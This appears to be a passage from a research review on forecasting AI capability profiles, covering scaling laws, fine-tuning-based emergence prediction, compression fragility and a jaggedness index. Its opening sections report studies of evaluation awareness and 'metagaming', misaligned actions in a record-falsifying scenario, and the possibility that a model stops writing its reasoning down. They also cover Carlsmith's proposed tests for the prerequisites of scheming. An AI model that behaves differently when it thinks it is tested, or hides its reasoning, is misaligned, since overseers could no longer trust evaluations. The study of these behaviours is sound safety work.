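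In a follow-up in March 2026, OpenAI also measured "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that exists outside the scenario's story. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. In one scenario it rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase. The training run included no alignment tests, which suggests that rewards on other tasks encouraged a general habit of thinking about what earns reward.

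We can infer little about the model's goals from the increase. In one scenario that OpenAI examined closely, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it had started. The model sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably, so it is hard to tell what it understood about its situation. Between the end of this run and the model's release, metagaming in a scenario about falsifying records fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing the reasoning down.

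The o3 results also start after pretraining, so they can't show when awareness first appeared. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) covers the earlier stages. It reports results from giving checkpoints of an open model the same 444 prompts from safety tests, eight times each. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. The share was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after direct preference optimization, and then rose about one and a half times during RLVR.

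Much of the rise during fine-tuning was probably imitation. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that, on 6,735 safety prompts, 21% of the fine-tuning answers, which DeepSeek-R1 had written, mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers in the next stage. A model that copies such remarks doesn't necessarily understand its situation. The RLVR increase is harder to explain as imitation, because the model learned from its own attempts in that stage. Bharadwaj and Kirk caution that leading models are trained differently and may not follow the same pattern.

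Written reasoning may also leave out what a model represents internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) compared models' internal activity after prompts announcing a real user and prompts announcing an AI evaluator, then used the average difference to score other prompts. In the OLMo 3 base models, the score already separated test questions from real users' messages. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. Across all the models, the score's correlation with what a model wrote about being tested was below 0.19.

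This is some evidence that pretraining helps models develop situational awareness later. But test questions differ from ordinary messages in style and subject, so a model could tell them apart without recognizing that someone was testing it. The results also depend on the prompts and the judge. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, Heidari and colleagues found at least weak signs of awareness in 3.4% of responses after supervised fine-tuning and 3.8% after direct preference optimization, whereas Bharadwaj and Kirk found a sharp fall between those stages.

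### Measurements that could settle the order

Researchers would have to measure all three things at the same checkpoints. In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith proposes testing the requirements for scheming separately in current models. Researchers could use similar tests to study their order.

| What to measure | A possible test | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the intended goal | Predict which of two answers the developers want, including cases where a careless rater would choose the other | Repeating familiar phrases about helpfulness |
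| Situational awareness | Apply facts about a training process to itself, without a hint to do so | Recognising the style of test questions |
| Long-term goals | Choose between reward on the current task and a better result after it ends | Playing a character that the prompt suggests |

The three tests have no common scale, so the choice of thresholds could change which property seems to appear first. Wheaton's argument also depends on how much corrective training happens between the points when the properties appear. Researchers should therefore count the examples on which the intended goal and a substitute would lead to different behaviour, and check whether the model's choices move towards the intended goal.

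Researchers could test the effect of order directly by starting from one checkpoint and training some copies on the intended behaviour before rewarding them on long tasks, and others in the opposite order, with several random seeds for each. If Wheaton is right, copies that learned the intended behaviour first should sacrifice it for a long-term goal less often. Researchers could also pretrain another group of models without text about AI, which could delay situational awareness and show whether its timing matters too.

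Ruling out rare behaviour would take thousands of trials. Carlsmith also warns that a model already scheming might hide its abilities, so researchers should start testing at early checkpoints, before a model has developed all three properties.

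## How well can a capability profile be predicted?

Testing for an ability before it appears requires some idea of when to expect it. The experts' forecasts described earlier put many tasks in the wrong order, but developers can also use results from smaller models. They may want to predict the order in which skills emerge under a familiar training recipe, how well a larger model will perform each skill, or how the whole profile will change after training with a new reward. Some of these are much harder to predict than others, and most methods predict only how well a larger model will perform.

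### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual method has two stages. A researcher trains small models of several sizes and fits a formula for their loss. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the standard one is

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where E is the loss that no model could avoid on that text, and the other constants come from the fit. Putting in the planned N and D gives the large model's expected loss. The researcher then plots the small models' accuracy on a task against their loss, fits a second curve, and reads off the accuracy at the expected loss.

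The second stage assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that this holds across model sizes and architectures, but only if the pretraining text stays the same. In their own small models, accuracy on easy science questions followed the same trend against loss for two different architectures.

Lourie and colleagues also looked at how small the models used for forecasting can be. They attribute the reputed failure of loss formulas on small models to poor tuning of settings such as the learning rate. They could find no reliable formula when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256, models of 4 to 34 million parameters gave an accurate forecast for one of 268 million. But beyond about a tenfold increase in size, forecasts from separate samples of runs diverged, mainly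 because each sample gave a different estimate of E.

Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 60% as the loss falls from 2.1 to 2.0. An error of only 0.02 in the predicted loss then shifts the predicted accuracy by about 6 points. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore skip the loss and fit accuracy directly to the computation used in training, C:

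−ln Q = A / C^α.

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. The formula has the same form as the one Schaeffer and colleagues used for getting several tokens right in a row, but it depends on computation instead of parameter count.

Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K's word problems. These predictions were accurate, but the extrapolation was fairly short. They also report that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its computation. That forecast covered average performance over many problems, and performance on individual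 problems didn't always improve with scale.

The direct method is of little use for predicting skills that small models lack. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy.

### A forecast from three small models

An invented example shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. A developer tests three small models on the same 200 questions, which have no answer options to guess from. The models were trained with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 arithmetic operations, and they answer 4 (2%), 10 (5%) and 24 (12%) of the questions correctly.

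The developer fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that becomes a straight line when accuracy is written as log odds:

ln(Q / (1 − Q)) = m + s × log₁₀ C.

The three log odds are −3.89, −2.94 and −1.99, which lie almost exactly on a line with a slope s of 0.95 per tenfold increase in computation. The line reaches zero log odds, or 50% accuracy, at about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, 125 times the computation used for the largest of the three models.

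However, a model that answers 12% of such questions correctly on average will often get five more or five fewer right on a particular set of 200. The table shows how changing only the largest model's score affects the forecast.

| Largest model's score | Slope per tenfold computation | Forecast for 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 200 | 0.82 | 5.0 × 10^24 operations |
| 24 of 200 | 0.95 | 1.3 × 10^24 operations |
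| 29 of 200 | 1.06 | 5.1 × 10^23 operations |

Changing the slope by about 12% changes the forecast by a factor of two to four, and the highest forecast is ten times the lowest. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, an equally likely error in the largest model's score would make the highest forecast only about twice the lowest.

A bigger test doesn't help with the choice of curve. The formula of Krajewski and colleagues, fitted to the original three scores, gives 1.9%, 5.4% and 11.7%, all within half a point of the real ones. But it predicts 50% accuracy at 4.9 × 10^25 operations, almost 40 times as many as the logistic curve. Both curves fit the small models well, so the three scores don't favour either one. A fourth model near 10^23 operations would help, since the logistic curve predicts 26% there and the other predicts 21%.

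### A few factors behind many benchmarks

Training a family of small models is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used models that were already public, an approach they call observational scaling laws. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Capability Salience Vector*. The researcher starts with a table of public models and their benchmark scores, and reduces it to a few underlying factors using principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise correlated columns. The researcher then relates these factors to computation, and finally links them to accuracy on the task of interest with a logistic curve.

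If scores on many benchmarks are correlated, a few factors can summarize them. A related method called Sloth treats these factors as skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, and allows model families to differ in how efficiently they turn size and training text into skill. A developer who knows its family's efficiency can then forecast a larger model's scores on many benchmarks at once. The method needs broad and comparable test results, and how far it can forecast depends on the range that public models already cover.

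For multiple-choice tests, the logistic curve needs a floor. Ge and colleagues write it as

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(S − β))),

where S is the model's score on the underlying ability, γ is the accuracy of random guessing, and α and β come from the fit. With four options γ is 0.25, so at the midpoint, S = β, accuracy is 62.5%. The model passes 50% earlier, when S is still 0.69/α below the midpoint. A forecaster who treats the midpoint as the 50% mark would put the emergence point too late.

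Ge and colleagues object to forecasting from computation alone. They trained two series of models with the same architecture on different proportions of the same sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. When trained with equal computation, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Average loss wasn't enough for forecasting either, since public models with equal loss on the test material could differ in accuracy.

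Ge and colleagues weight tokens differently because correctly predicting the next number in a calculation may reveal much more about mathematical ability than correctly predicting "therefore". Their algorithm learns a weight for each token in 550 benchmark examples so that the weighted loss tracks accuracy across more than 50 public models. They report mean squared errors of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points. Computing the weighted loss requires running the model on the examples, so the method estimates what an existing model or checkpoint can do. Forecasting a future model's accuracy would still require a separate prediction of its weighted loss.

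### Skills that small models seem to lack

None of these curves helps predict a skill on which every available model scores at chance, and developers often most want warning of such skills. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, propose a method for these cases. Fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in smaller models than prompting alone does, and using more examples makes it appear in even smaller ones. A researcher can therefore fine-tune a range of small models on different amounts of data, fit a curve for how the point where models begin to score above chance shifts with the amount of data, and extrapolate it to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

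Suppose the smallest model that beats chance on a task has 1 billion parameters when fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, 2 billion when fine-tuned on 1,000, and 4 billion when fine-tuned on 100. If the pattern continues, a model with only ten examples in its prompt should beat chance at about 8 billion parameters. A researcher could then forecast the prompted ability without having trained a model that shows it.

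Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks where larger public models had already improved. In some cases it correctly forecast whether models with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That is a short range, but a developer could still use a pass-or-fail forecast to decide whether to prepare a test for the next model. The method needs a set of examples for each task, which are easy to write for school mathematics and much harder to write for running a company. It also can't predict a skill that nobody thought to write examples for.

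### How many tasks scale predictably

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) makes the sceptical case by individually re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly along the expected curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, accuracy got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or jumped.

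This is a serious problem for forecasting a profile, because that involves comparing tasks. With 18 predictable tasks out of 46, both tasks are predictable in only 153 of the 1,035 possible pairs, or 15%. A forecaster might still order other pairs correctly, since a noisy task can be clearly easier than another, but with much less reason for confidence.

Lourie and colleagues also found that small choices could reverse a comparison. They used CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on program code. Two research groups had also tested ten of the same tasks with slightly different procedures, and their trends differed visibly on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, for example,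 rose and fell in one group's results but scaled cleanly in the other's.

One objection to the 39% figure is that it counts only tasks that fit a particular kind of curve. Lourie and colleagues treat sudden, S-shaped improvement as unpredictable because such a curve is hard to extend from its flat early part. This is reasonable for a forecaster who has only small models, but the improvement may still follow a regular curve that a wider range of models would reveal. Their own example of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, supports this. One group's results showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend appeared in the other group's wider range.

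Krajewski and colleagues' twelve successful forecasts are a more direct reply. But they chose popular benchmarks, left out scores near chance and kept the training recipe fixed, so they avoided several conditions that caused trouble in the 46 tasks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds prompt length to the formula and reports good fits on held-out models across a thousandfold range of computation, again for selected tasks. These results show that forecasting can work for well-behaved tasks, but they don't show what share of tasks are well behaved.

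Better-tuned small models might remove some of the noise. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues are optimistic about forecasting loss but not abilities. They recommend using loss to choose between model designs, which doesn't require knowing which abilities a given loss will bring.

### The order in which skills fail

A finished model may also hold information about the order of its skills. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight open models to see which abilities failed first. They added random noise to the weights, set some weights to zero, switched off neurons and removed whole layers. They also tested three compression methods that developers use to make models cheaper to run: Wanda and SparseGPT, which remove weights that matter little, and GPTQ, which stores each weight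 with fewer bits.

The models did 16 tasks, such as adding numbers, naming capitals and answering science questions. Wang and Bagci describe the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that survives as

c = e^(−n × h),

where h is the strength of the damage, shared by all tasks, and n is the fragility of a particular task in a particular answer format. Under this model, different kinds of damage take a model through the same sequence of losses at different speeds.

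The measurements mostly agree. Within a model, the order of tasks under one kind of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90 with the order under another, and 0.875 with the order under compression. Across models, the correlations were above 0.92 for the compression methods Wanda and SparseGPT but only about 0.1 for GPTQ, so models do not share an order under every compression method.

As models were damaged, they kept the ability to do a task longer if they had originally given the right answer a much higher probability than the most likely wrong one. They retained facts longer if the answers were common in a large open collection of text. Multi-step arithmetic became more fragile with each number added to the sum. These results resemble the pattern described by the data view of learning, in which models learn frequent and simple skills early.

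The answer format affected fragility as much as the task did. Writing the bare answer was about 1.5 times as fragile as choosing between options, putting it in a structured template was 2.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice was 8 times as fragile. Damage that left a model with 90% of its ability to choose the right option would therefore leave 85% of its ability to write the bare answer, 77% with the template, and 43% when writing the answer twice. Most of the extra losses in the templates came from broken formatting, and the correct answer was often still present. Wang and Bagci also recalculated 13 published rankings of tasks by fragility, either correcting for chance or comparing tasks in the same format. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed.

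Fragility can be used to forecast a compressed model's profile. Wang and Bagci measured each task's fragility under random damage, estimated the strength of the compression from four tasks, and predicted accuracy on the other twelve. The typical error was 11 to 12 points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every ability shrinks by the same fraction. Predictions based on fragilities measured in other model families were almost as accurate. An error of 12 points is large, but two runs of the same random damage also differed by about that much. Four long tasks, including coding and step-by-step reasoning, didn't reliably keep their places in the fragility ranking.

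None of this shows that models lose skills in the reverse of the order in which they gain them. If they did, a developer could estimate the order of learning from one finished model, without checkpoints. Researchers could test the idea by damaging the final OLMo-2 models and comparing the order in which skills are lost with the emergence order that Liu and colleagues found, using the same tasks and answer format.

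### Predicting one field from another

A model's ability in one field would be easy to forecast if tests in another field revealed it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with transcripts, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use. The researchers gave an AI judge pairs of correct solutions to easy problems, one from a new model and one from an older model of known ability, and asked which came from the more capable model. They used the judge's choices to forecast how the new model would do on harder problems.

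Across 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26 on the researchers' scale of ability, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one. The judge was far from perfect. In one pair, it preferred the more detailed derivation and missed a mistake in it.

Transcripts from coding and cybersecurity, where models use tools over many steps, also predicted ability in mathematics and science. The errors were between 0.08 and 0.31, about as low as with mathematics and science transcripts. But mathematics transcripts predicted coding ability with an error of 2.52 and science transcripts with 1.59, neither significantly better than the 2.14 from assuming the average.

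Prediction works only from coding to mathematics, probably because the transcripts differ in what they reveal. A long coding session shows a model planning, making mistakes and recovering, while a correct solution to an easy mathematics problem may show only that the model could apply a standard method. The one-way result doesn't establish that coding ability includes mathematical ability. A correlation between two abilities is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain the difference. The comparison involves few models, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

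Other evidence also suggests that ordinary question tests are not enough to predict how models handle work over many steps. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, compared 15 models' benchmark scores with their behaviour on banking customer-service tasks. They left out one developer's models at a time and predicted their behaviour using data from the rest. Benchmark scores partly predicted all seven measured behaviours, including planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors, but much remained unpredicted.

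Guo and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on all seven benchmark measures, including reasoning (70.6 to 66.2) and use of knowledge (91.0 to 87.5). But Claude scored higher on all seven behaviours, including planning (81.6 to 70.4) and choosing actions (58.4 to 39.7). A forecast based only on the benchmarks would have put the two models in the wrong order on every behaviour. All the tasks came from one simulated bank, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere.

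### A single number for unevenness

Profiles are awkward to compare because they contain many numbers. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a jaggedness index that summarises how uneven a model's abilities are by human standards. For each task i, they subtract the average human score from the model's score x and divide by the standard deviation of human scores:

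z_i = (x_i − human average_i) / human standard deviation_i.

The index J is the standard deviation of a model's z values across tasks, with each z capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one extreme score can't dominate. A model with the same z on every task has a J of zero, whether it is above or below people.

In the paper's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME, the mathematics competition, and 1.02 below it on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above the average on AIME and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, for a J of 0.91. The newer model did better on both tests, and its scores were less uneven because its puzzle score rose more.

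With only two tasks, J is half the gap between their scores, and it depends heavily on the people used for comparison. Morris and colleagues compared the models with mathematics experts on AIME and with people in general on the puzzles. If they had used ordinary adults for AIME too, both models might have reached the cap of 3 there, which would have made the indices 2.0 and 1.3. The cap also hides differences among superhuman abilities. A model beyond 3 on every task would count as perfectly smooth, even if it were barely past that level at writing and far past it at mathematics.

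The index could still help test claims about training. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or supervised fine-tuning may increase jaggedness by improving performance on specific goals. They suggest developers could check this by calculating J at each stage of development, but they have not done so themselves. The index can't replace a profile, because a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at puzzles can have the same J as one with the opposite strengths.

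### What to measure before training

The order in which a model learns skills under a known recipe is the easiest part of its capability profile to forecast. Even models from different families learn simple tasks in a fairly similar order, so a developer who keeps the text, objective and tokenizer the same has good reason to expect a similar order too. The developer can check this by training a small model on the planned text with several random seeds, recording how often one skill comes before another on matched tasks, and counting how often the text exercises each skill. Liu and colleagues' method of reconstructing learning curves could reduce the amount of testing needed. The forecast does not cover skills that no small model learns.

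Predicting scores at a larger scale is harder than predicting the order in which capabilities improve. A developer can correctly predict that coding will improve before law and still be wrong by a factor of ten about when either reaches 50%. The developer needs well-tuned small models at several widely spaced sizes, all trained on the planned mixture, and tests with enough questions to measure low scores. Before using a curve, the developer should fit it without the largest small model and check whether it predicts that model's score. If two curves pass this check but disagree about the planned model, the forecast range should include both predictions. For tasks still at chance, fine-tuning the small models on examples may give a little advance warning of improvement.

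A capability profile is hardest to predict when models are trained with a new reward, because the reward can break the pattern that connected earlier results. In the transcript study, judges drew on models from late 2024 to predict the mathematical ability of models released in early 2025. Their mean squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, which they underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On the simplest scale of this kind, a gap of 2.5 units means predicting an 8% chance of success on a problem that the model solves half the time. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error, so the unfamiliar style of the transcripts wasn't the whole cause.

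Before training with a new reward, a developer should measure how often the base model already solves the practice problems. A short pilot run would then show how fast the model improves and what else changes. The developer should test both the skills the reward covers and those it doesn't, because training could improve or weaken the others too. The pilot should start from the largest base model available, even if the run has to be short, because a small model that rarely solves the practice problems might learn almost nothing from a reward that would quickly improve a large one.
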